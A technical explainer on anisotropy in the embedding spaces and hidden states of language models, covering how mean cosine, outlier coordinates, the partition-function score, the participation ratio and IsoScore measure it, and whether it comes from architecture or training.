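# Anisotropy in learned embedding spaces: how it is measured, and whether it comes from training or from the architecture

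## What it means for an embedding space to use few of its dimensions

Neural networks that process language, speech or images represent their inputs as vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers called coordinates. A language model turns each word or word fragment into a vector, and a speech model does the same for each short stretch of sound. A vector with d coordinates marks a point in a space of d dimensions, called an embedding space. These spaces have many dimensions. In the six recent language models that *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) compares, the number ranges from 576, in the small SmolLM2-135M, to 7,168, in DeepSeek-V3.

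Vectors in a space of that size can point in many directions, but in practice they often leave most of the space empty. They may all point roughly the same way, or they may differ from each other mainly along a few directions. A set of vectors is isotropic if it uses all directions evenly, and anisotropic otherwise. Researchers first treated anisotropy as a defect because it gives unrelated words high similarity scores, which complicates tasks such as search. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) lists several later results that count against treating it simply as a defect.

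A token embedding is the learned vector that represents one vocabulary item at the network's input, and it is the same wherever that item occurs. A hidden state is the vector the network computes at a given layer for one particular token, audio frame or image patch, so the word "bank" has a different hidden state in every sentence. A model can have fairly isotropic token embeddings and extremely anisotropic hidden states.

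### Angles, means and variances

The usual way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors x and y is $\frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\| \|y\|}$, where $x \cdot y$ is the dot product (multiply matching coordinates and add up the results) and $\|x\|$ is the length of x. The cosine doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, and it is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Averaging it over many randomly drawn pairs gives the mean cosine, the most common single measure in this literature.

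For an isotropic set, the mean cosine is 0. In high dimensions the individual cosines are also close to 0, with a typical size of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.016 for vectors with 4,096 coordinates. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, checked this by drawing random pairs from isotropic distributions. The cosines clustered more tightly around 0 as the dimension grew, and typical transformer averages were well outside the range expected by chance. Even a mean cosine of 0.2 is therefore a strong sign of anisotropy in a space with 4,096 dimensions.

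The other basic quantities describe a cloud of points as a whole. Its mean is the vector of average coordinates. Its variance along a given direction is the average squared distance of the points from the mean, measured along that direction. The covariance matrix is a table with d rows and d columns. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates, and its other entries are covariances, which measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. The matrix determines d perpendicular directions, called principal components, that have zero covariance with one another. The variance along each principal component is called its eigenvalue. The cloud is round if the eigenvalues are equal, and flat or elongated if a few are large and the rest are tiny.

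### Two clouds in the plane

Two sets of four points are enough to show that "anisotropic" covers two different conditions.

Cloud A consists of (11,0), (9,0), (10,1) and (10,−1), with mean (10,0). All four points lie in nearly the same direction from the origin, and the average cosine similarity over the six pairs is 0.993. Subtracting the mean moves the points to (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1), which are evenly spaced around the origin. Both eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are 0.5.

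Cloud B consists of (3,0), (1,0), (−1,0) and (−3,0), and its mean is the origin. All its variance lies along the horizontal axis, so the eigenvalues are 5 and 0, and one of the two dimensions is unused. The average cosine over its six pairs is −0.33. With more points and the same symmetry, the average would approach 0, because each point would have about as many others on the opposite side of the origin as on its own. Average cosine alone would therefore not distinguish a large version of cloud B from an isotropic cloud.

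Cloud A has a common shift, meaning that its mean lies far from the origin relative to the length of its vectors. Some papers call this drift. The distance has to be relative because multiplying every vector by ten moves the mean ten times further out but leaves every angle unchanged. Cloud B has uneven spread, meaning that its variance around the mean is concentrated in few directions. Subtracting the mean removes a common shift but does not affect uneven spread.

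The two conditions are easy to confuse when looking for a cloud's main directions without first subtracting the mean. In cloud A, the average squared coordinate is 100.5 horizontally and 0.5 vertically, so an uncentred analysis assigns 99.5% of the total to the horizontal direction even though the cloud is perfectly round. The same thing happens in real networks. In *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined a deep layer of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 language model and found a cosine of almost 0.99 between the mean vector and the leading direction of the uncentred data. A dominant direction in an uncentred analysis may therefore simply be the common shift.

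### The parts of a transformer

Most of the evidence on anisotropy comes from transformers, the type of network behind current language models. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes the form now standard for text generation. Text enters as a sequence of tokens, and a table supplies the token embedding for each one. A stack of layers, each containing a self-attention sublayer and a feed-forward sublayer, then transforms these vectors.

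A transformer passes information between tokens through self-attention. Three learned matrices turn each hidden state into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key, divided by the square root of their dimension, gives a score for that pair. A function called softmax then converts a token's scores into positive weights that add up to one. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The token's output is the average of the values under these weights. Attention can be sharp, with nearly all the weight on one token, or flat, with the weight spread over many. A transformer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, and another matrix combines their results.

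The feed-forward layer handles each token separately. One matrix maps the hidden state to a longer vector, an activation function changes each coordinate of that vector, and a second matrix maps the result back to the original size. Without the activation function, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix. The simplest common choice, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. GELU is a smooth function with a similar shape. Both treat positive and negative inputs differently, which affects how networks with random weights behave.

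A residual connection adds each sublayer's output to its input. A hidden state is therefore the sum of the token embedding and the outputs of all sublayers so far.

Layer normalisation keeps the vectors at a workable scale. For each hidden state, it subtracts the mean of that vector's own coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset to each coordinate. Many recent models use a variant, RMSNorm, that skips the subtraction. Subtracting this mean does not generally remove a shift common to all the vectors, because the mean is taken within each vector rather than across them. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization* (2024) points out that the operation treats each vector independently, whereas batch normalisation uses statistics from a whole batch of data. Batch normalisation applied to cloud A would subtract (10,0) and centre the cloud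 on the origin. Layer normalisation, leaving aside the learned scale and offset, would send all four points of cloud A to (1,−1). Two dimensions exaggerate the effect because they allow almost no other output, but in larger spaces too, vectors that share a direction can still share one after layer normalisation.

After the last layer and a final normalisation, the unembedding matrix turns the last hidden state into a score for every item in the vocabulary. Each score is the dot product of the hidden state with the vector for that item, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Some models use the same matrix for the token embeddings and the unembedding, which is called weight tying. In these models, when training changes the output vectors to improve prediction, it also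 changes the input vectors.

### From static word vectors to GPT-2

Both forms of anisotropy were found in word vectors before transformers became dominant. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, studied static word vectors, which stay the same in every context, from methods such as word2vec and GloVe. Every set they tested had a common shift, with its mean well away from the origin. The length of the mean vector was about a quarter of the average word vector length in a set trained with the CBOW method (0.29 against 1.14), and just over half in one trained with the skip-gram method (1.25 against 2.32). Uneven spread remained after they subtracted the mean. Variance fell almost exponentially over roughly the first 10 of 300 principal components and then levelled out. A word's position along the top two components correlated with its frequency, so some of the directions with the most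 variance reflected frequency more than meaning.

Their remedy was to subtract the mean and then delete the top few components, about one for every hundred dimensions. This reverses the normal practice of discarding the weakest components as noise. They tested it by comparing the similarity of word vectors with human ratings of how similar the words are. Across seven datasets and two sets of vectors, agreement improved in 13 of 14 comparisons, by an average of 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The exception was GloVe on the oldest dataset, where agreement fell by 2.6 points.

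Context-dependent vectors proved far more anisotropic. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured the mean cosine between the hidden states of randomly chosen words in every layer of three language models: the transformers BERT and GPT-2, and ELMo, which uses an older recurrent design. The input sentences came from a set of similarity benchmarks. In GPT-2, the mean cosine was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to nearly 1 in layer 12, the last, where the vectors of two unrelated words point in almost the same direction. Higher layers were generally more anisotropic in BERT and ELMo too, although BERT's second-to-last layer was more anisotropic than its last. The only layer that wasn't anisotropic was ELMo's input layer, which builds a vector from a word's spelling and uses no context.

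Ethayarajh described the vectors as occupying a narrow cone. This description fits cloud A but is of little use for cloud B, because a high mean cosine is evidence of a common shift and doesn't show how the vectors vary within the cone.

Since nearly all the context-dependent layers were more anisotropic than the input layers, he suggested that high anisotropy is inherent to making vectors depend on context, or at least a by-product of it. But all three models had finished training, so comparing their layers cannot separate the effects of architecture from those of training. Vectors can also be anisotropic without depending on context, as the static skip-gram vectors of Mu and Viswanath already had a substantial common shift. If those vectors were all equally long, a mean vector 0.54 times that length would correspond to a mean cosine of about 0.29, which is well below that of GPT-2's last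 layer but far from zero for vectors with 300 coordinates.

### Current models

The pattern has survived the move to newer and larger models. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured hidden states in 21 language models, each at the layer where its representations of different languages overlap most. The mean cosine there ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. They also counted how many principal components it takes to cover 98% of the variance, and on this count two models with the same mean cosine and the same vector size could hardly differ more:

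| Model | Mean cosine | Components for 98% of variance | Dimensions available |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 | 4,096 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 | 4,096 |

OPT-6.7B resembles cloud A. Its variance is not perfectly even, which would require 4,015 components, but it uses most of its dimensions. Qwen3-8B combines the conditions of both clouds, with a large common shift and almost no variance outside a plane. Its true number of components may be one, because the counting procedure never returns fewer than two.

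Other choices of data and preparation give less extreme figures. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) reports on a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, which also has 4,096 dimensions. The study centred the vectors and scaled them to equal length. The top 50 directions held 40% of the variance for one set of texts and 47% for another, where an even spread would give 1.2%. This is strongly uneven, though much less so than in Qwen3-8B. The two models' results are not directly comparable, because scaling to equal length limits how much a few very long vectors can contribute to the total variance.

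For token embeddings, Shravan found mean cosines between 0.01 and 0.13 in five of his six models, and 0.45 in SmolLM2-135M. The mean cosine was 0.02 for the token embeddings of Qwen3-32B, against 0.99 for the middle-layer hidden states of the smaller Qwen3-8B. GPT-OSS-120B has a mean cosine of only 0.05, but Shravan calls it by far the most anisotropic of the six because its mean vector has a length of 22, compared with 0.35 or less in four of the others. If its token embeddings are similar to one another in length, each must be nearly 100 units long, and a mean vector of length 22 is modest by comparison.

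A direction with little variance can still carry useful information. Holmström and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify, from a hidden state, which of ten languages a word belonged to. In the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, a classifier restricted to the two dominant components did no better than guessing, while one restricted to everything else was right at least 96% of the time. So "using few dimensions" describes where the variance lies, while the information a model needs may lie in the thousands of directions with little variance.

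### Three questions in the word "inherent"

Ethayarajh's remark started an argument that the titles of later papers have kept going. *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* appeared in 2023. Godey and colleagues answered that it is inherent to self-attention, and in the same year Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, answered that it is not. Much of the apparent contradiction goes away once the word "inherent" is split into three separate questions:

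1. Is anisotropy present before training, when the weights are still random?
2. Does training create anisotropy, or enlarge what was there?
3. Can a trained network of the same architecture be without it?

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A network could begin with closely aligned vectors and learn to spread them out, or begin with evenly spread vectors and acquire a shift within the first few thousand steps. Researchers need only a network with random weights to study the state before training, and Li and colleagues found that hidden states in such networks already contract toward a common direction. To study the effect of training, researchers have to follow a single model through its checkpoints, the copies saved along the way. Cao and colleagues did this with their Qwen3 model and found that the mean vector generally grew relative to the overall size of the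 hidden states.

One good counterexample would show that a trained transformer can do without anisotropy. Machina and Mercer offer the larger models of Pythia, a family of openly released language models, whose embedding spaces they found to be isotropic. If this finding holds for both common shift and uneven spread, anisotropy is not inherent in the strict sense of being unavoidable. The finding would still be compatible with most of what Godey and colleagues observed: an untrained transformer block makes its inputs slightly more alike, and as BERT-style models train, their queries and keys drift along shared directions while attention grows sharper. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that they showed sharp attention and anisotropy occurring together, but did not prove that sharp attention is impossible without anisotropy.

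## Average cosine similarity and the partition-function score

Since 2019, many papers have followed Ethayarajh in defining anisotropy by the mean cosine, although the mean cosine is only one sign of anisotropy. An older score, based on the partition function, comes from work on static word vectors, and researchers still apply it to vocabulary matrices. Both measures reduce a cloud of vectors to one number, and clouds with very different shapes can get the same number.

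### What the mean cosine depends on

Divide each of n vectors by its own length and call the results $u_1, \dots, u_n$. The cosine of a pair is now just its dot product. Let $\bar u$ be the mean of these unit vectors. Its squared length is the average of all n² dot products, including the n products of a vector with itself, which all equal 1. Taking those out gives the average over distinct pairs:

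$$\bar c = \frac{n\,\|\bar u\|^2 - 1}{n-1}$$

With thousands of vectors, the mean cosine $\bar c$ is practically equal to $\|\bar u\|^2$, so in practice it depends only on the length of the mean unit vector $\bar u$.

For cloud A, the mean unit vector is about (0.9975, 0). Its squared length is 0.995, so the formula gives an average cosine similarity of 0.993. In cloud B the unit vectors cancel out, so the average is −1/3 for four points and −0.01 for a similar cloud of 100. A perfectly round cloud of 100 points whose unit vectors cancel out has the same average as the larger version of cloud B.

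Mean cosine does not measure how variance is spread across directions. Every unit vector has squared length 1, and this equals the squared length of the set's mean vector, $\|\bar u\|^2$, plus the total variance around that mean. In a large set, $\|\bar u\|^2$ is approximately the mean cosine $\bar c$, so the total variance is about $1-\bar c$, whether it covers a thousand directions or lies along one. When mean cosine is close to 1, a small increase in it corresponds to a large increase in the ratio of shift to variance, $\bar c/(1-\bar c)$, which is 9 at a mean cosine of 0.90 and 99 at 0.99.

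The formula uses the mean of the unit vectors, which can differ from the mean of the original vectors. For example, many copies of the points (3,0), (−1,0), (−1,0) and (−1,0) have their mean at the origin. But three quarters of them point left, so the mean unit vector is (−0.5,0) and the mean cosine is 0.25. So a moderate mean cosine can come from a few long vectors that balance many short ones, without any common shift.

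When vectors all have the same length, the square root of their mean cosine equals the length of their mean vector divided by that shared length. If the token embeddings within each of Shravan's models have roughly equal lengths, this ratio is 22% for GPT-OSS-120B and 36% for Llama-3.2-1B, even though Llama's mean vector is about 60 times shorter than GPT-OSS's.

### One large coordinate

A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so the mean cosine also splits into one contribution per coordinate:

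$$\bar c = \sum_{k=1}^{d} \operatorname{mean}\!\left(\frac{x_k\, y_k}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}\right)$$

where the mean runs over pairs of vectors x and y. Suppose that vectors have 768 coordinates. In 767 of them the values are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and in the last one every vector has the value 50. The squared length of a vector is about 767 + 2,500 = 3,267, and the dot product of two vectors is about 2,500, so the mean cosine is about 0.77. Deleting that single coordinate brings it down to about 0. A value of 28 would already be enough for a mean cosine of one half.

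If the large coordinate is instead +50 in half of the vectors and −50 in the other half, the mean cosine is 0, as in an isotropic set. But each cosine is close to either 0.77 or −0.77, and the other 767 coordinates together typically change it by only about 0.01. Ranking these vectors by similarity would therefore sort them by the sign of the large coordinate.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, looked for both effects in the 768-coordinate hidden states of four transformers: GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa (a retrained BERT) and XLNet. They took 85,000 tokens from Wikipedia, drew 500,000 pairs and calculated each coordinate's contribution to the mean cosine. Then they deleted the coordinates with the largest contributions, recomputed the cosines of the same pairs, and measured how much of the variance in the original cosines the new ones explained. A low percentage in the last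 two columns means the deleted coordinates had largely determined which pairs counted as similar.

| Vectors | Mean cosine | Share of largest coordinate | Share of largest three | Variance explained without the largest | Variance explained without the largest three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% | 81.9% | 23.2% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
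| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% | 56.6% | 30.1% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 12.4% | 15.0% |
| word2vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 7.7% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 29.6% | 98.7% | 95.4% |

The static word vectors in the last two rows have no such coordinates, and neither do the input layers of GPT-2, BERT and XLNet. In those layers, cosines computed without the three largest coordinates still explain more than 99% of the variance. RoBERTa's input layer is a partial exception, at 77%.

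Timkey and van Schijndel conclude that anisotropy is an artefact of the cosine's sensitivity to a few outlier dimensions, and not a property of the space as a whole. The second claim is better supported than the first. The vectors do lie far from the origin, and the measurements show that most of that distance is along one to three axes. Cloud A's common shift is similarly confined to the first coordinate, and it is not an artefact.

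The shares in the table can also make the remaining coordinates look more isotropic than they are, because an outlier dimension lengthens every vector and so shrinks the terms of all other coordinates. If the 767 ordinary coordinates of the first example had a mean of 0.5 instead of 0, together they would contribute only 7% of the mean cosine. But if the outlier were removed, the mean cosine of the rest would be 0.2, a substantial shift in a space of that size. A small share therefore does not prove that the rest of the space is isotropic, and one has to remove the outliers and measure again. Timkey and van Schijndel did this when they repeated Ethayarajh's analyses, and found the results extremely sensitive to the outliers.

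These coordinates reflect, in large part, position and punctuation. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the mean cosine between tokens in the first position of their input is above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020) also linked the persistent outliers in BERT and RoBERTa to positional information. The outliers often affect predictions much less than they affect the cosine. When Timkey and van Schijndel set the dominant coordinates in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet to zero, the predicted probabilities hardly changed. The mismatch was smaller in BERT.

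Their remedy is standardisation, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides the result by that coordinate's standard deviation. Subtracting the mean is enough when the outlier is constant. If the outlier alternates between +50 and −50, its mean is already 0 and subtraction changes nothing, but the division turns those values into +1 and −1, so the coordinate has no more weight than any other.

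The same difference appeared when Timkey and van Schijndel compared the models' similarity scores with four sets of human ratings. Subtracting the mean substantially improved agreement in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outliers have exceptionally high variance. Standardisation improved agreement in nearly every layer of every model, apart from the early layers of BERT. After standardisation, scores from the last layers matched the human ratings about as well as scores from the middle layers, so the poor results that earlier studies had reported for last layers came largely from the similarity measure.

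Standardisation can also leave anisotropy in place, because it adjusts each coordinate separately. For example, the points (3,3), (1,1), (−1,−1) and (−3,−3) have the same variance in both coordinates, so dividing by the standard deviation shrinks both equally. The points still lie on a single diagonal line, with no variance in the perpendicular direction.

### After subtracting the mean

If the common shift were the only problem, subtracting the mean would solve it. Biś, Podkorytov and Liu came close to this view in *Too Much in Common* (2021), where they argued that token embeddings in transformers have drifted in a common direction, for reasons related to token frequency, and that the narrow-cone picture is misleading. After subtracting the mean, they found the embeddings nearly isotropic.

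Only a measure of variance can show whether a centred set of vectors is isotropic. In any centred set of n vectors, the average dot product between distinct vectors equals minus the average squared length divided by n − 1, which is practically zero when n is large. Unless the lengths are very unequal, the mean cosine will be close to zero too, even for a cloud as flat as cloud B.

Other kinds of vectors remain anisotropic after centring. Mu and Viswanath's static word vectors kept much of their variance in about ten directions. After Timkey and van Schijndel subtracted the mean, one to three coordinates still determined most of the differences in cosine similarity in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. Neither result refutes Biś and colleagues, who studied token embeddings, but both show that their finding has to be tested separately for hidden states.

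Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021) defended isotropy differently, by looking at neighbourhoods within the cloud. In *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, they found isolated clusters and low-dimensional manifolds (roughly, curved sheets) among the hidden states of models such as BERT, and argued that isotropy does exist in the space from this perspective. But a cloud can be isotropic within every cluster and strongly anisotropic overall. Suppose we add to cloud A its mirror image around (−10,0). Each half spreads equally in every direction about its own centre, but across all eight points the variance is 100.5 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. A sheet, unlike a round cluster, is itself a case of uneven spread, since vectors on it leave the perpendicular directions almost empty.

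*A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy* (2021) tested the local claim more strictly. It grouped hidden states with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres, and subtracted each cluster's mean before measuring isotropy. The clusters of BERT and RoBERTa were almost isotropic, but GPT-2's were still far from isotropic, which contradicts Cai and colleagues. The paper suggests that the disagreement may come from Cai and colleagues' use of cosine similarity. This is plausible, because a mean cosine near zero in a centred cluster reveals almost nothing about the cluster's shape. The evidence for local isotropy is therefore reasonable in BERT and RoBERTa but much weaker in GPT-2.

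### The partition-function score

Arora and colleagues observed in 2016 that a certain sum over all word vectors should be nearly the same in every direction if the vectors are isotropic. Ding, Martinkus and colleagues (2021), in *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers*, give the usual form of the resulting score. Let $w_1, \dots, w_n$ be the rows of a matrix W, one for each vocabulary item, and let c be a vector of length one. Then

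$$Z(c) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\,c\,\cdot\, w_i}, \qquad I(W) = \frac{\min_c Z(c)}{\max_c Z(c)}$$

where c runs over the eigenvectors of $W^\top W$, which are the main directions of the uncentred vectors. $Z(c)$ is the partition function. It is the sum by which softmax would divide if the last hidden state were c and W were the unembedding matrix. A score of 1 means that the sum is the same in all tested directions, and a score near 0 means that at least one direction stands out. Directions between the eigenvectors could give a still smaller minimum or a larger maximum, so the score can only overstate the isotropy over all directions.

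For small t, $e^t$ is approximately $1 + t + t^2/2$. Applying this to every term, with μ for the mean of the vectors and Σ for their covariance matrix, gives

$$\frac{Z(c)}{n} \approx 1 + c\cdot\mu + \tfrac{1}{2}(c\cdot\mu)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^\top \Sigma\, c$$

The second and third terms depend on the common shift. The last is half the variance along c, so it depends on the spread. Because the score combines these terms, a low value could come from either the shift or the spread.

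The proportions of the mixture depend on how long the vectors are. When they are short, the squared terms are much smaller than the linear one, so the score responds mainly to the shift. The exact scores for the two clouds, at three sizes, show how strong this effect is:

| Cloud | Mean cosine | Score at full size | Score at one tenth | Score at one hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (common shift) | 0.993 | 0.00005 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
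| B (uneven spread) | −0.33 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Angles and the relative sizes of the variances stay the same along each row. Yet cloud A's score goes from the worst possible to a good one, and cloud B, which has an empty dimension, ends up scoring as almost perfectly isotropic. Only the mean cosine is independent of magnitude, although *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes both measures that way.

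The arbitrary sign of each eigenvector is a smaller problem. If c is an eigenvector, so is −c, and software may return either. The two give different sums whenever the mean has a component along c. For cloud A at one tenth of its size, including both signs would lower the score from 0.37 to 0.14.

Ding and colleagues also report a variant of the score, the standard deviation of $Z(c)$ across the eigenvectors divided by its average. Lower values mean more isotropy. For multilingual BART, a translation model, they give a score of 0.88 and a variant of 0.60. If the smallest sum is 88% of the largest, the standard deviation cannot exceed about 7% of the average, so the two figures cannot both follow from the stated definitions. A value as high as 0.60 would be possible if the calculation had left out the division by the number of directions.

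The partition-function score makes sense for an unembedding matrix. The matrix contains a vector for every token in a fixed vocabulary, so there is no sampling error. The score also responds to vector length, which is defensible here because length affects the model's logits.

Hidden states lack these advantages. Kulkarni and colleagues calculate the score only for the unembedding matrix because, they argue, a limited sample of hidden states cannot reflect the global geometry. The exponential makes the sampling problem worse, because a few long vectors can account for nearly the whole sum. In XLNet's last layer, Timkey and van Schijndel found a coordinate that averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08. A single token with that value adds about $10^{78}$ to the sum along that axis. The score is then effectively zero, however evenly the vectors are spread across the other 767 coordinates.

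### Measures that disagree

Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 small language models, with 4 to 75 million parameters outside the embeddings, and compared three measures on their unembedding matrices. The partition-function score was close to 0.5 for most models. The mean cosine varied widely, and so did the effective rank, which measures how many directions a matrix uses. Models with a low effective rank tended to have a high mean cosine, but so did some models with a high effective rank. This can happen when vectors share a common shift but are otherwise spread fairly evenly.

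The partition-function score varied mainly with weight decay, a training setting that continually shrinks the weights. Models with little weight decay had low scores and high mean cosines, but their effective ranks differed. The researchers suspect that these models' vectors grow unchecked along a few directions and that the exponential in the score magnifies this growth. Because the score depends strongly on vector length, some of the drop could come from longer vectors alone.

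A comparison of Turkish language models separates shift from spread more clearly. In *MoganBert-TR*, Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay (2026) passed the same 400 sentences through four encoders (models that turn text into vectors but don't generate text) and averaged the hidden states of each sentence into one vector. The ratio in the third column is calculated from the paper's mean cosines.

| Encoder | Mean cosine | Shift relative to variance, $\bar c/(1-\bar c)$ | Variance in the top direction |
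|---|---|---|---|
| MoganBert-TR | 0.984 | 62 | 8.2% |
| TabiBERT | 0.941 | 16 | 6.8% |
| ModernBERT-TR | 0.923 | 12 | 9.2% |
| BERTurk | 0.785 | 3.6 | 6.3% |

All four models are strongly anisotropic by mean cosine, and MoganBert-TR is far worse than BERTurk. Their shares of variance in the top direction are similar, and ModernBERT-TR's is the largest. These shares must be for centred vectors, since without centring the top direction in MoganBert-TR would hold about 98% of the variance if the vectors are similar in length. The 6 to 9% in the top direction is still far above an equal share, which would be about 0.25% because 400 centred vectors can span at most 399 directions.

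Averaging the token vectors in each sentence also raises the mean cosine, because it cancels much of the variation between tokens and preserves their common shift. If single tokens had a mean cosine of 0.5, the mean cosine between averages of 20 independent tokens would be about 0.95. The real effect is smaller because tokens in the same sentence are not independent, but mean cosines for sentence averages are still not comparable with those for individual hidden states.

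Yılmaz and colleagues also trained two versions of their own model for 10,000 steps each. The first learned to fill in masked words throughout, while the second spent the first quarter of its training predicting the next word. The top direction accounted for 28.1% of the variance in the first version and 11.9% in the second, but the mean cosine hardly differed, at 0.973 and 0.960. In search by cosine similarity, the second version ranked the right passage first for 10.9% of queries, compared with 3.0% for the first.

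The researchers attribute the gap to a dominant direction that pulls all vectors together and hides the differences between them. That describes a common shift, which both versions have. A direction with a large share of the variance instead strongly affects which passages score higher than others, as in the example with +50 and −50. This explanation would fit their search results better, but two training runs cannot separate the effect of the geometry from the other effects of changing the training task.

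Some disagreements are about definitions. Machina and Mercer call embeddings isotropic if they are uniformly distributed around the origin, so by their definition cloud A is not isotropic. IsoScore ignores the mean and considers only how evenly the variance is spread, so by its definition cloud A is perfectly isotropic.

Meyer and Buys (2026), in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, showed that mean cosine and IsoScore can each be changed with little effect on the other. They continued training nine language models on ten African languages, in some runs with a penalty on the mean cosine of the hidden states. Averaged over the languages, this penalty lowered the last layer's mean cosine by 0.18 to 0.69, depending on the model, and changed no model's IsoScore by more than 0.011. Qwen3-8B had the largest drop in mean cosine, and its IsoScore was unchanged to three decimal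 places. In other runs, a penalty on uneven spread raised IsoScore in all nine models, by up to 0.029, while the mean cosine stayed within about 0.06 of its value after ordinary continued training.

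## Measures based on the covariance matrix

IsoScore belongs to a group of measures that depend only on how vectors vary around their mean. *IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) starts from a strict definition, under which a distribution is isotropic when its covariance matrix is proportional to the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. All coordinates then have the same variance, and no two are correlated. Cloud A meets both conditions. The diagonal points (3,3), (1,1), (−1,−1) and (−3,−3) meet only the first, because their covariance is 5, as large as both variances, and the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix are 10 and 0.

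A distribution is isotropic when all $d$ eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ of its covariance matrix are equal. Real embeddings never satisfy this exactly, so researchers measure how unequal the eigenvalues are, using each one's share of the total variance, $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$. Making every vector ten times longer changes the partition-function score but not these shares.

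### The participation ratio

The participation ratio is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, PR is k. It ranges from 1, for points on a line, to d, for an isotropic cloud. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, describe it as a soft count of nonzero eigenvalues. One additional tiny eigenvalue raises the rank of the matrix by one but hardly changes PR. The measure is much older than language models. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) cites a 1970 paper by Bell and Dean for it.

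PR is also closely related to cosine similarity. For centred vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

$$\frac{1}{PR} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} (x_i \cdot x_j)^2}{\left(\sum_i \|x_i\|^2\right)^2}$$

If the vectors all have the same length, the right-hand side is the average squared cosine over all n² pairs, including each vector paired with itself. Squaring prevents positive and negative cosines from cancelling, as they can in the mean cosine. In a large version of cloud B, every cosine is 1 or −1, so the mean cosine is about 0, but the mean squared cosine is 1, which gives a PR of 1. In an isotropic cloud, the mean squared cosine is $1/d$, consistent with the typical cosine magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ for random pairs.

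### IsoScore step by step

IsoScore turns the eigenvalues into a score between 0 and 1. A four-dimensional cloud with eigenvalues 4, 1, 1 and 1 illustrates the procedure.

1. Rotate the cloud so that its axes are the principal components. The variances of the new coordinates are the eigenvalues, (4, 1, 1, 1).
2. Treat this list as a vector and rescale it to length $\sqrt{d}$, which is 2 here. The result is (1.84, 0.46, 0.46, 0.46).
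3. Measure its distance from (1, 1, 1, 1), the list that an isotropic cloud would produce. The distance is 1.26.
4. Divide by the largest possible distance, $\sqrt{2(d-\sqrt d)}$, which occurs when a single direction has all the variance. That maximum is 2 here, so the result, called the isotropy defect δ, is 0.63.
5. Convert the defect into a fraction of dimensions in use, $\varphi = (d - \delta^2(d-\sqrt d))^2/d^2$. This gives 0.645.
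6. Rescale linearly so that the lowest possible fraction, $1/d$, becomes 0 and the highest stays at 1. The formula is $(d\varphi - 1)/(d-1)$, and the final score is 0.53.

Most of this machinery cancels out. Let $\hat\lambda$ be the rescaled list from step 2. Both $\hat\lambda$ and the all-ones vector have squared length d, so their squared distance is $2d - 2\sum_i \hat\lambda_i$. The sum $\sum_i \hat\lambda_i$ equals $\sqrt d$ times the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the length of the original list, and that ratio is $\sqrt{PR}$. Therefore

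$$\delta^2 = \frac{2d - 2\sqrt{d \cdot PR}}{2(d-\sqrt d)} = \frac{d - \sqrt{d\cdot PR}}{d-\sqrt d}$$

Inserting this in step 5 leaves $\varphi = (\sqrt{d\cdot PR})^2/d^2 = PR/d$, and step 6 becomes

$$\text{IsoScore} = \frac{PR - 1}{d - 1}$$

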